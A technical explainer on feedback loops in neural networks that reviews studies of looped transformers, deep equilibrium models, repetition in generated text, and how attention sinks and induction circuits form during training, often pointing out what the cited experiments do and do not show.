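A single intervention can also have a lasting effect in this network, as in the example with A and B. The researchers started a level with two partly drawn routes already in the network's state, 13 and 7 squares long. When both were two squares short of the target, the longer one won because its activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was two squares short, the shorter one won.

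Another feedback loop includes the game. The network's plan leads to a move, the move changes the board, and the new input cancels the part of the plan that the network has carried out. Editing the box channels changed the next move in 86.3% of cases, which supports the claim that the plan leads to the move. The evidence for the cancellation comes from the weights and from measured contributions to the channels.

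A channel can have different meanings at different ticks, even though the ticks share weights. For example, one channel in the last layer marks the player's position at the first tick of a move, but at the last tick it is active across the whole board if the next move is to the left. Anyone drawing a merged graph would have to decide whether to give this channel one node or two.

### Looped language models

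A *looped transformer* passes its state through the same block of layers several times before producing an output. This adds computation without adding weights. Token positions still have a fixed order, so feedback within a pass can run between layers but not from later tokens to earlier ones.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models for 128 loops on 256 maths questions and measured how far earlier states were from the final one. The states settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama to which other researchers had added a loop, but kept drifting in Ouro.

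In a settled model, the state can change from layer to layer, but it repeats the same cycle on every loop. If the block has four layers and its output no longer changes, layer 1 receives the same input as on the previous loop and gives the same output, so layer 2 does too, and so on through layer 4.

Attention patterns also became stable. This adds little evidence about feedback because it almost follows from the stable states. The same weights applied to nearly the same input must give nearly the same attention, and Blayney and colleagues prove a bound on the difference. More surprisingly, Ouro's attention patterns were similar from loop to loop over the first eight loops, although its state was drifting. They changed considerably when the model ran for many more loops than in training.

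The loops also repeat the same stages of processing. The researchers measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In most of the models, the spread rose and fell within each loop much as it does over the full depth of a comparable ordinary transformer. Huginn's pattern did not match that of any ordinary model they knew of.

Once the state settles, further loops don't change it, so any useful computation must happen earlier. In Huginn, a probe's accuracy at reading answers to science questions from the state improved for about ten loops and then levelled off, which suggests that the early loops do useful computation. However, the study didn't test whether changing a feature in one loop affects another feature in the next, so it doesn't show which features influence each other.

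It does include a controlled experiment on the loop as a whole. The researchers trained small Parcae models, each with a different value of a single multiplier that sets how much of the state carries over directly into the next loop. Training used at most 16 loops. With a multiplier of 0.25, the model's predictions and stages of processing stayed stable when it ran for more loops than that. With a multiplier of 1, its state kept growing, its predictions got worse and its stages drifted. This shows that the strength of the direct carry-over affects stability, but not that features influence each other.

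### Does each loop carry out one step?

With ordinary text, it's hard to know what a model should have worked out after each loop. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a task whose intermediate results are all known. The model receives a starting node, a number of hops and the arrows of a cycle of 16 numbered nodes, listed in random order. If the cycle contains 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9, four hops from 3 lead to 9.

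They trained small transformers on this task from scratch. A "4×8" model loops through a block of four layers eight times, so it applies 32 layers in total. With the same training settings, all five 4×8 models solved the task, while none of five ordinary 32-layer models did, even though these have eight times as many weights. At a lower learning rate, four of the five ordinary models also solved it. Looping thus made the task easier to learn but isn't necessary to solve it.

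If each loop carried out one step of an algorithm, a probe should find the first node after loop 1, the second after loop 2, and so on. Sesodia and colleagues tested this with eight hops in models with different numbers of loops:

| Model | Loops | Where the nodes became readable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2×16 | 16 | About one hop per loop in two of three runs, finishing by loop 12 |
| 4×8 | 8 | Roughly one hop per loop, but two loops for the first hop and later two hops in one loop |
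| 8×4 | 4 | Several hops per loop |

So the number of hops per loop depends on how many loops the model was trained with. The comparison is between separately trained models, so it doesn't show that a single model can change its number of hops per loop when it is run for more or fewer loops.

In an ordinary 32-layer model that solved the four-hop task, only the starting node was readable in the first 25 layers, and the remaining nodes all became readable between layers 26 and 30. Wenquan Lu and colleagues had found little sign that Huginn takes a step in every loop, and Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Huginn's more varied training could be one reason.

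The model might not use the readable nodes to produce its answer. To test this, the researchers gave the 4×8 model a second question about the same cycle with a different starting node. After a given loop, they copied the states at the end of the second question and at the first digit of its answer into the model's processing of the original question, then ran the remaining loops. In two of the three main runs, the model always gave the second question's answer when they copied the states after loop 2 or later. In the third, it did so from loop 6 onward.

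This single-step intervention shows that the final answer depends on the recurrent state passed from one loop to the next. It doesn't show that the state contains the current node and that each loop moves it forward. The intervention could give the same result if the state already contained the final answer in some form, or a code for the starting node.

A harder test, in which the second question has a different cycle, can tell these possibilities apart. The original run should continue from the copied node along its own arrows, but it mostly did not. The expected node appeared in around 6% of answers, which is the chance level, except in one of five 4×8 runs, where it reached 19%. One possible reason is that the state refers to places in the prompt, which correspond to different nodes when the arrows change. For now, the causal evidence for a walk from node to node is much weaker than the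 evidence from probes.

### Networks defined by an equilibrium

Some networks take the fixed point of a loop as their output. Instead of running for a set number of loops, a *deep equilibrium model* looks for a state z that its update leaves unchanged:

z = T(input, z)

A small change in the input that adds e to every update acts like the lasting push on the earlier linear loop, whose effects added up over successive trips. Let J be the matrix of effects that the state's parts have on one another in a single update. If the effects shrink fast enough from trip to trip, the total is

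(I + J + J² + …)e = (I − J)⁻¹e

The matrix inverse therefore includes influence along every path through the loop, however many times it goes round.

Park and Kang (2026), in *Mutual Equilibrium*, apply this to a model with two states, such as one for an image and one for a text. Each state's update uses its own input, its own previous value and the other state. If each state were a single number, the formula for the image state would be

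total influence = 1 / (1 − a − bc / (1 − d))

Here a and d are the effects of the image state and the text state, respectively, on their own next values. The text state affects the image state with strength b, and the image state affects the text state with strength c. Park and Kang call a the *self-influence* and bc / (1 − d) the *cross-modal influence*. The cross-modal influence goes from the image state to the text state, possibly around the text state's own loop, and back. In the real model, a, b, c and d are matrices.

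For example, let a = 0.2, b = 0.4, c = 0.5 and d = 0.5. The cross-modal influence is 0.4, so a lasting push of 1 on the image state moves it by 1 / (1 − 0.2 − 0.4) = 2.5. If a researcher holds the text state fixed, the same push moves the image state by only 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25. Half of the total change therefore depends on the loop through the text.

The trained model doesn't fit this account well. It stops after ten updates, each of which goes only part of the way to the new value. The sum over all trips converges only if the spectral radius of J, which gives the long-run growth factor per trip, is below 1. For one trained model per benchmark, the paper reports:

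| Benchmark | Spectral radius after 10 updates | Score after 10 updates | Score after 300 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMU-MOSEI (sentiment in videos) | 0.965 | 53.9 | 51.8 |
| VCR (questions about scenes) | 1.011 | 62.8 | 55.5 |
| Hateful Memes | 1.083 | 70.7 | 56.6 |
| VQA v2 (questions about images) | 1.340 | 62.8 | 27.4 |
| SNLI-VE (whether a picture supports a sentence) | 1.689 | 75.0 | 53.2 |

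On four of the five benchmarks, the sum doesn't converge, so the inverse, even if it exists, can't be read as a total over trips round the loop. Each update moves the model only part of the way to a fixed point, so more updates bring it closer, but they also make its answers worse. The formula describes the model at equilibrium, which isn't the state that gives the best answers.

Park and Kang found that removing the connections between image and text lowered accuracy on VQA v2 by 4.2 percentage points, while allowing only one update lowered it by 0.7. Information from the other modality therefore helps, and repeated updates help a little. But removing the connections stopped influence in both directions, so the larger drop could come from losing influence in only one of them. On CMU-MOSEI, removing the connections made no clear difference.

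In another version of the model, the loop was available but had almost no effect. This version was trained with a penalty for states that were still changing. On VQA v2, the model avoided the penalty by almost closing the gate that lets new information into the state. The state stopped changing, as at a fixed point, but practically no information passed between image and text. Accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 63.3% without the penalty. Accuracy didn't recover when the researchers kept the penalty but forced the two states to respond to each other again.

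None of these experiments tests the influence formula itself. To test it, one could add a small constant to the image state at every update, run the model until it settles, and measure how far the image state moves, then repeat this with the text state clamped. With the numbers in the example, the image state should move by 2.5 times the constant in the first run and 1.25 times the constant in the second.

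## Feedback through generated text

An ordinary transformer has no recurrent connections, but it is part of a feedback loop whenever it generates text. The last layers determine the probabilities of the next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the first layer receives it at the next position. A feature in layer 30 can therefore influence a feature in layer 2 at a later position. Because this influence travels through the generated text, it is still true that components affect only later layers within each forward pass.

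### Two routes to later positions

Information also travels between positions without passing through the text. At each position, an attention head computes a *key*, which determines how much later positions attend to it, and a *value*, which is the content they receive. Models usually store the keys and values in a *key-value cache* to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

The key-value cache can't carry influence to a lower layer, because each layer attends only to keys and values from the same layer. A change to the activations after layer 30 can affect layers 31 and up at later positions through the cache, but it can affect layers 1 to 30 only by changing the generated text, which becomes input at later positions.

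Generated text carries much less information than the residual stream, which consists of thousands of numbers at each position. A token is a single choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, which is less than 17 bits. There can also be a threshold below which an internal change doesn't affect the text. Under *greedy decoding*, the model always writes the most probable token, so raising a token's probability from 10% to 40% changes nothing if another token is still at 45%. Under random sampling, the same increase changes the text in some runs. Once a token has changed, every layer at every later position can respond to it.

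### Holding the text fixed

A researcher can measure how much of an effect passes through the text by making the same intervention in two runs. In the first run, the model generates freely. In the second, the researcher feeds it the text it generated without the intervention (a procedure called *teacher forcing*). With the text fixed, only the cache can carry the effect to later positions. The difference between the effects in the two runs is the part that passes through the text.

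Suppose a researcher pushes an "anger" feature by 1 after layer 20, at one position only. The push raises the chance that the next token is an angry word from 10% to 60%. At the next position, a layer-3 feature is 1 for an angry word and 0 for any other. A layer-25 feature is twice the layer-3 feature, plus 0.3 times the earlier push, which arrives through the cache. The averages over many runs are:

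| Condition | Layer 3 | Layer 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No push | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Push, free text | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Push, text from the unpushed runs | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| No push, text from the pushed runs | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The push raises the layer-25 feature by 1.3, but by only 0.3 when the text is held fixed, so the other 1.0 comes from the change in the text. The last row shows a direct measurement of that part, made by giving the angry text to a model without the push. Berg and Kaiser made this kind of comparison by rerunning their models on the same passages without steering.

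The two parts add up to the total because the example is linear. In a real network, the angry text might have a larger effect with the push than without it.

The layer-3 result doesn't need the fixed-text run, because a push after layer 20 can reach layer 3 only through the text. The same is true of layer 20 itself, so a researcher can test for feedback by pushing a feature at one position, letting the model generate, and reading the same feature in the same layer at later positions. Any change must have come through the text. The push has to end before the reading starts, or the reading will include it. With random sampling, the researcher also needs many runs, since two runs diverge even without a push.

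### How repetition strengthens itself

The best-studied loop of this kind is repetition, in which a model gets stuck writing the same phrase. *Induction heads* partly explain it. These are attention heads that develop during training and that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a text contains "Anna Kowalski" and "Anna" later appears again, an induction head attends to "Kowalski" and makes it more likely as the next token.

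Each time the model copies a phrase, the attention head has one more place to copy from. Suppose the head gives a matching position 50 times the weight of a non-matching one, and a text contains one match and 100 other positions. The match then gets 50/150, or 33%, of the attention. After the model copies a five-token phrase, there are two matches and 104 other positions, so the matches get 100/204, or 49%. After a second copy, the three matches get 150/258, or 58%.

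An attention head computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so they don't contain the head's own output at that position. If a head's copying makes it copy more strongly later, the influence must have gone through the generated text.

A language model's output becomes its input by design, so to establish this feedback loop for the model as a whole, researchers only need to test whether repeated text makes further repetition more likely. For a particular head or neuron, they have to test both whether it changes the text and whether the changed text changes its activity.

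### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that take part in repetition. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. For every neuron, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens before and the 30 tokens after the repetition began. They called the neurons with the largest increase *repetition neurons*.

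Setting these neurons to zero from the start of the repetition reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Adding 1 to their activations in texts without repetition made repetition more common. Changing random neurons had a smaller effect, although activating them also made many texts repetitive.

The neurons' activity grows as the repetition continues, which is evidence that repetition also increases their activity. The researchers selected the neurons for their initial jump, so only the further growth is informative. Something in the text must cause this growth, since the text is the network's only input. Repetition is a more likely cause than the text's length, because the stretch is only 30 tokens long.

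Both halves of the loop have some support, but the experiments don't test them together. Hiraoka and Inui kept the neurons either off or on for the rest of the text, so each repeat could have depended on the intervention at that moment. A better test would be to activate the neurons for a few tokens, stop intervening, and see whether the resulting text keeps them active.

### Ablating heads and neurons together

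Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, asked how repetition neurons relate to induction heads. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ten labelled examples and asked it to classify a new sequence, such as XHXH (a pattern) or ZEWF (no pattern). They then ablated 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers, the top 3% of induction heads, or both, and measured *recall*, the share of sequences with a pattern that the model labelled correctly.

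Across five tasks, recall fell by 38 to 68 percentage points without the neurons and by 53 to 77 points without the heads. Without both, it fell by more than 90% on three tasks. Doan and colleagues conclude that the heads detect repetition and then activate the neurons, which produce the repeated output.

The joint ablation doesn't show this. If the heads worked only by activating these 250 neurons, removing the heads as well would do no further damage, because the neurons would already be at zero. The extra damage suggests that at least some of the heads' effect doesn't depend on these neurons, and perhaps goes through others. The heads may still activate the repetition neurons, but testing that requires ablating the heads and measuring the neurons' activations. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that their account of what the components do is based only on changes in performance.

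The classification tasks also can't reveal a loop through the text, because the answer is a single token. The relevant experiment is a smaller one on 100 repetitive texts, in which the researchers ablated either heads or neurons from the point where the repetition began. Ablating the top 3% of induction heads cut repetition sharply, but ablating more of them brought some of it back, and ablating random heads also had some effect. Ablating the late neurons cut repetition by up to 40%. Again, these results show that the components affect the text, but not how the text affects them.

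During generation, heads and neurons could influence each other. Within a forward pass, an induction head in a middle layer can affect a neuron in a late layer. The neuron can then make a repeated token more likely, and that token gives the head another match at later positions. A test of the neurons' effect on the heads is therefore needed, and it is practical. Researchers can set the neurons to zero for one token, let the model continue, and measure whether the heads attend less to earlier copies. Doan and colleagues measured only the texts.

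### How a loop begins

Induction heads need something to copy, so they explain how repetition starts less well than they explain how it continues. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared loops that a model fell into on its own with loops prompted by a repeated phrase. They had Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, continue 16,000 sentence openings with greedy decoding, and 82% of the continuations became repetitive. For each loop, they made a second prompt containing only the repeated phrase, twice. Both prompts led to the same repeated tokens, so any difference inside the model had to come from how the loop began.

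Mahaut and Franzon estimated how strongly each attention head favoured the token that would continue the loop over the most likely alternative. Two heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 9, favoured repetition after both natural openings and copied phrases. After natural openings, their contributions jumped at the second repetition. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something else produces the first few repeats, which then trigger the copying heads. Another head, in layer 8, favoured repetition only after natural openings, and one in layer 10 only after copied phrases.

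This account of a loop through the text is plausible and fits the timing, but Mahaut and Franzon didn't ablate any heads. The different contributions also don't prove that there are two separate mechanisms. Ablating the layer-8 head after both kinds of prompt could show whether it matters only after natural openings. In the smallest model they studied, with 70 million parameters, the same two heads dominated after both kinds of prompt.

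The study has better evidence about the effect of repeated text on the model as a whole. The probability of the next repeated token rose from one repetition to the next. More importantly, the researchers varied the number of copies in the prompt and made the sampling more random. Randomness was much less effective at breaking the loop when the prompt contained several copies. Because the researchers controlled the number of copies, this experiment tests the half of the loop that runs from text to output.

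### Removing repeated text from the cache

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on that half during generation. It monitors the last 256 tokens for signs of a loop: few different words, text that compresses easily, and a long run of very confident predictions. If the signs persist, it deletes the stored keys and values of the repeated stretch. It keeps those of the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the earlier text, and some of the recent text that isn't part of the loop.

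The researchers tested it with greedy decoding on prompts designed to cause loops. Some asked for data from long news texts in a strict format, and others asked the model to keep correcting and expanding its own draft. They compared it with a full cache and two other ways of limiting the cache to 1,024 positions. StreamingLLM keeps the first few positions and the most recent ones, while H2O keeps positions that have received a lot of attention. The share of texts that ended in a loop was:

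| Cache | Data, Qwen3 1.7B | Data, Llama 3.2 1B | Drafts, Qwen3 1.7B | Drafts, Llama 3.2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 100% | 100% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| StreamingLLM | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| H2O | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| LoopGuard | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Texts could run to 2,500 tokens, and the loop count excluded any shorter than 2,480, so it would have missed loops that ended earlier. But the texts produced with LoopGuard were also much more varied, which suggests that the improvement is real.

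Timing also seems to matter. A version that pruned the cache whether or not there was a loop intervened 12.5 times per text on average, and 79.8% of its texts still ended in loops. The full method intervened only 4.8 times per text, though even that suggests that the models tended to fall back into repetition.

Removing access to the repeated text usually stops the repetition, which is good evidence for a loop at the level of the whole model, but it doesn't show which components take part. The experiment also can't distinguish the effect of the repeated words themselves from the effect of what higher layers stored while the model wrote them, because Xu and colleagues delete the stored keys and values in all layers.

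Reusing a full cache can't itself strengthen the feedback loop, although some have argued that it does. Apart from rounding, the stored keys and values are the ones the model would compute again from the same text. But a second loop can arise if the cache keeps tokens based on the attention they receive, as in H2O. Repeated tokens attract attention, so they stay in the cache and attract more. On the drafting prompts, H2O looped more often than the full cache by 5 to 6 percentage points. Part of this difference may come from the smaller cache, because StreamingLLM, which doesn't use attention to choose which tokens to keep, also looped more often than the full cache.

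### Errors that lead to more errors

A model may make more mistakes because it reads its own earlier ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On every turn it receives a word, looks up that word's number, and adds it to a running total. An answer counts as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake doesn't automatically cause another.

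A model's accuracy falls over a long conversation, but that could be due to length alone. To test whether earlier errors also contribute, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with no errors in the history, which is an effect of length, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Earlier errors also lowered the accuracy of larger models, but not of models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites these results and describes a related weakness: inserting blocks of text disrupts a counter that a model writes down and reads back at every step far more than it disrupts the processing of each step.

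Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the text and showed that errors there cause later errors. A model's output becomes part of its input, so its own errors complete a feedback loop if they affect it in the same way as the artificial ones. The loop's effect depends on how much earlier errors raise the error rate. Suppose a model with a clean history makes errors on 2% of turns, and each percentage point of errors in the history adds 0.3 points to that rate. The error rate e then settles where e = 2 + 0.3e, at about 2.9%. If each point added 0.9 instead, the rate would settle at 20%.

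Sinha and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so their results don't identify a feature that carries the effect. They suspect the effect comes from training models to predict likely text, because a conversation full of errors is likely to continue with more of them. One could test this inside the network by looking for a feature that responds to errors in the history and clamping it while leaving the errors in the text.

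### Drift over a conversation

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) projects a model's internal activations onto the main direction that separates the different roles it can play, and averages the result over each reply. Three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters drifted away from the usual assistant role most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy. They were generally stable in coding conversations, and occasionally moved back towards the assistant role in writing conversations.

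The drift could come from a loop in which an unusual reply makes the next one more unusual. But the user's messages are also part of the text, and someone who keeps asking for emotional support could cause the same change without any feedback. Researchers could test which explanation is right by keeping the user's messages and replacing the model's earlier replies with ordinary assistant replies. If the activations then stayed near the assistant role, the model's own text would have caused the drift.

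*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. No human user took part, so the drift must depend on the opening prompts and the text the model generated. Showing that early drift causes later drift would still require replacing some of the generated text.

### What steering shows when the text can change

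Many steering studies push a feature while the model writes a long text and then examine that text. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used both fixed text and freely generated text, but for different purposes.

The effects of steering at one position on later outputs were calculated with the tokens in between held fixed. These effects shrank with distance, so most of the analysis was limited to about eight further positions. This result covers only effects that travel through the cache. The effect of steering may not fade when the model writes freely, because a single changed word can affect everything that follows.

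In Shafran and Geva's steering tests, the models wrote up to 50 tokens freely while being steered at every step, and another language model scored how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The median score rose by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, when they used only the steering directions that most affect the output. These scores combine the effects of the current steering, earlier steering stored in the cache, and the text written so far. Shafran and Geva don't compare the same steering on fixed and freely generated text, so their results don't show how much of the effect came through the text.

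Their formulas suggest how a loop could arise. For a small push, the change in the probability of a concept's words is the product of three factors: how strongly the push affects the output at all, how well it favours the concept's words, and how responsive the context is to the concept. The last factor is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's words. If P rises from 1% to 10% after the model writes one such word, this factor rises from about 0.1 to 0.3, so the same push has about three times the effect if the other two factors stay the same. Each word could therefore make the next push more effective, though the study doesn't test this.

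Feedback through generated text also complicates claims about causal direction. Suppose that, within a pass, a harm feature in layer 10 affects a refusal feature in layer 20, and never the reverse. A researcher increases the refusal feature, lets the model generate text, and finds that the harm feature is higher 50 tokens later. The model may have generated "that would be dangerous", and those words may have raised the harm feature. The result would show feedback from refusal to harm through the text, but not that refusal affects harm while the model processes a request. If the researcher repeats the intervention with the text fixed, the harm feature in layer 10 won't change.

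## Feedback between components during training

Within a forward pass, a later component can't change an earlier one's activations, but during training it can change what the earlier one learns. Each training step computes a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and a *gradient*, which gives how fast the loss would change with each weight. The step then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An early weight affects the loss only through later layers, so its gradient depends on how those layers currently process the early layer's output.

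### How a later weight affects an earlier one

Take a network with one weight in each of two layers. The input is 1, the first layer multiplies it by a, the second multiplies the result by b, and the right output is 1. If the loss is ½(1 − ab)², each training step makes these changes:

change in a = rate × (1 − ab) × b

change in b = rate × (1 − ab) × a

In the forward pass, the first layer's activation is a, whatever b is. But the change in a during training is proportional to b, so a doesn't change when b is 0.

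With a learning rate of 0.1 and both weights starting at 0.1, a reaches 0.9 after 31 steps. Clamping b at 1 from the start reduces this to 21 steps. Clamping a instead speeds up b by the same amount, so each weight helps the other grow, even though activations pass only from the first layer to the second.

Components that don't feed into each other can still affect each other's training. Suppose two heads in the same layer write a and b, the output is a + b, and the target is 1. Each training step changes both a and b by the learning rate × (1 − a − b), so the more one head learns, the less is left for the other to learn. If a researcher clamps a at 1, training shrinks b to 0.

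A can feed B in the trained network without having had to form before B. In the two-layer example, the first layer feeds the second, but neither weight has to form first. Ablating A in the trained network tests whether A feeds B, but not whether A had to form before B.

### Attention sinks and value drains

In many attention heads, most positions attend mostly to the first token, whatever it is. Such a token is an *attention sink*. A head's attention weights at each position must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to attend to something. The sink's value vector is usually very small, and researchers call its shrinking a *value drain*.

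If a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink with a value of 0, its output is a tenth of what it would be if it divided all its attention among the other tokens in the same proportions. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the sink as a gate that controls how much each head contributes.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) claims that attention sinks and value-state drains reinforce each other during training. A token with a small value vector attracts attention because attending to it does little harm, and this attention makes its value vector even smaller.

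A simplified head shows how this could work. Suppose its output should be 0, but the other tokens contribute 1 on average. The head gives the first token, whose value is v, a weight of w. Its output is wv + (1 − w), and the loss is half the square of that. The last two columns show how strongly training pushes w up and v down:

| w | v | Output | Push to raise w | Push to lower v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
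| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As claimed, lowering v from 0.5 to 0 strengthens the push on w, and raising w from 0.5 to 0.9 strengthens the push on v. But the loop reinforces itself only over part of the range, because in the last row the first token's value exactly cancels the other tokens' contribution and nothing pushes w any higher.

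*Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (Bu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient reaching a token's value vector from each position is the gradient at the head's output multiplied by the attention weight. A token with a weight of 0.9 therefore receives a gradient 90 times as large as one with a weight of 0.01 from the same position. This is also true of useful tokens, whose value vectors don't shrink. High attention makes a value vector change faster, but the vector shrinks only if the head's output is unwanted.

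### What the theory proves

Guo and colleagues analyse a one-layer model with one attention head. They assume that the rest of the network already predicts the next token, so the head can only make the prediction worse. They then study each half of the claim while holding the other half fixed.

First, they fix the first token's value at a harmless setting and let training change the attention score, the number from which the head computes the attention weight. The disturbance from the other tokens is roughly proportional to e^(−score), and training raises the score at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−2 × score). The score therefore grows like ½ log t, where t is training time, so training ten times as long raises it by about 1.15.

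The harmless setting adds the same amount to every next-token logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This amount can be any size without doing harm, so the result shows that attention moves to a token that does no harm, not that a smaller value attracts more attention.

If the score is instead fixed and the value can change, the value settles at a harmless constant plus a part that cancels what the other tokens contribute. The size of the score does matter here, because that part is proportional to e^(−score). Raising the score by 2.3 makes it about ten times smaller.

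When both quantities can change, any score is stable if the value already cancels the other tokens, as in the last row of the table. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to allow a stable model without a sink, but say that models end up with high scores in practice. One likely reason is that the theory assumes the same mix of earlier tokens at every position, while in real text the mix varies, so no single value vector can cancel it. The theorem supports each half of the claim separately but doesn't prove that the two form a self-reinforcing loop.

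### Two curves that move together

Guo and colleagues use a task with 64 characters to observe attention sinks forming. After most characters, the next one follows from fixed probabilities based on Shakespeare's text. After the trigger characters "t", "e" and space, the next one is a copy of the character before the trigger. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP learns the probabilities and the single attention head learns to copy. Removing the head ruins the copying but doesn't affect the other predictions, so the head is not needed after non-trigger characters, where it attends to a start token.

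The network learns both parts of the task almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. After that, the attention score on the start token keeps rising and the token's value keeps shrinking. From step 1,000 to step 10,000, the score grows roughly with the logarithm of time, as predicted. Its growth then speeds up before levelling off at around step 100,000.

Guo and colleagues also examined saved versions of OLMo 7B, an open language model, from different points in training. They averaged over the heads in layer 24, using one short prompt. Attention to the first token and to full stops rose quickly, then stayed above 90%. The values of these tokens fell far below those of other tokens between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the attention score on the first token continued to rise.

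Guo and colleagues treat this joint movement as evidence of mutual reinforcement, but one-way influence or a common cause could produce the same curves. For instance, as the rest of the network improves, a head may become unnecessary at more positions, which could separately raise the attention on the sink and shrink the sink's value. Many quantities rise or fall steadily during training, so two of them will often correlate even if neither affects the other.

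Training curves also don't show whether a head's attention to a token or the shrinking of that token's value comes first. In Bu and colleagues' account, the head first directs its spare attention to a convenient token, and training then shrinks that token's value. Fu and colleagues suggest from their training curves that the value shrinks first, so the head can attend to the token with little effect on its output. They add that the attention and the small value may develop together.

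### Interfering with one half

Changing the architecture before training gives better evidence than comparing curves. Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax, the function that makes attention weights add up to 1, with one that lets a head attend to nothing. On the character task, neither a sink nor a drain formed. This fits the claim that attention to a token shrinks its value vector, because the value vector gets no gradient when the token's attention weight is 0. But the change also removed the head's original need for a sink, so it doesn't test whether small values attract attention.

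Bu and colleagues' design targets the effect of attention on the value. It multiplies each token's contribution by a gate between 0 and 1, which the network computes from that token's own value vector. When the gate is near 0, the token contributes almost nothing and its value receives almost no gradient, even if the token gets all the attention. A head can therefore suppress a token's contribution without shrinking the token's value.

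On the character task, the start token's value stayed about as large as other tokens' values, and the sink didn't form. Interrupting one process thus stopped the other, as one would expect if the two form a feedback loop. A gate computed from the token's input instead of its value had a weaker effect.

However, the loop account doesn't fully explain this result. A start token with a closed gate adds as little to the head's output as one with a value of 0, so it should still attract spare attention. The missing sink suggests that the gate did more than interrupt one influence, perhaps by giving the head another way to keep its output small. Bu and colleagues also tested the gate in two small language models, BERT and OPT-125m. In BERT, it reduced the largest activation norm from 812 to 33 without making predictions worse. But these tests measured extreme activations and prediction quality,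 so they don't show how attention and value affected each other.

Some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, have a *learned sink*, a number added to the total when the head normalises its attention weights. The head can give attention to this sink, which has no token or value vector. For the loop, this is like fixing a value vector at 0 from the start of training. Heads still learn to use the sink, so attention can collect on a harmless target without a value vector having to shrink during training.

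This supports the first half of the claim, but it's not a controlled test. The learned sink's score is the same at every position, while a token's score depends on the position attending to it. Fu and colleagues also note that the first token still gets substantial attention in some models with a learned sink, such as DeepSeek-V4.

Fu and colleagues also set the first token's value to zero in models that had finished training, which hardly affected performance. This confirms that the trained models don't need whatever remains of that value. The experiment can't show whether the shrinking helped the sink form, because the sink already existed.

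At a sink token, the residual stream often has an unusually large norm. Guo and colleagues zeroed the first layer's output in a small model with this property. The norm returned to normal, and the sink and the value drain in the next layer disappeared. But when they trained with SGD instead of Adam (two common rules for turning gradients into weight changes), sinks formed without the large norm. So the sink in the trained model depends on the first layer's output, but the large norm doesn't have to develop during training before a sink can form.

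### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested more directly how parts of a circuit depend on one another during training. From the first training step, they clamped one part to the behaviour it has after training and observed how the rest developed.

In one experiment, small two-layer transformers without MLPs learned a matching task. The network receives two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again, whose label it has to give. The labels change from one sequence to the next, so the network can't memorise them. For a while it only guesses between the two labels in the sequence, and then its accuracy rises abruptly to nearly 100%.

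Singh and colleagues divided the circuit that solves the task, which includes an induction head, into three parts:

- *Layer 1* attends to the previous token and copies it forward, so that each label's position also contains its character.
- *Matching* makes the head in layer 2 attend to the label of the right character.
- *Copying* turns that label into the output.

To keep the tests simple, they left only one induction head active in layer 2. The loss developed as follows:

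| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | All three parts | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of one layer-1 head | Everything else | Much the same |
| Layer 1 | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
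| Layer 1 and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Layer 1 and matching | Copying | Smooth decline from the start |

The plateau completely or almost completely disappears when only one part is left to learn. The abrupt improvement in normal training therefore seems to happen because the parts depend on one another, as in the example with a and b. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy and focused on the other two parts.

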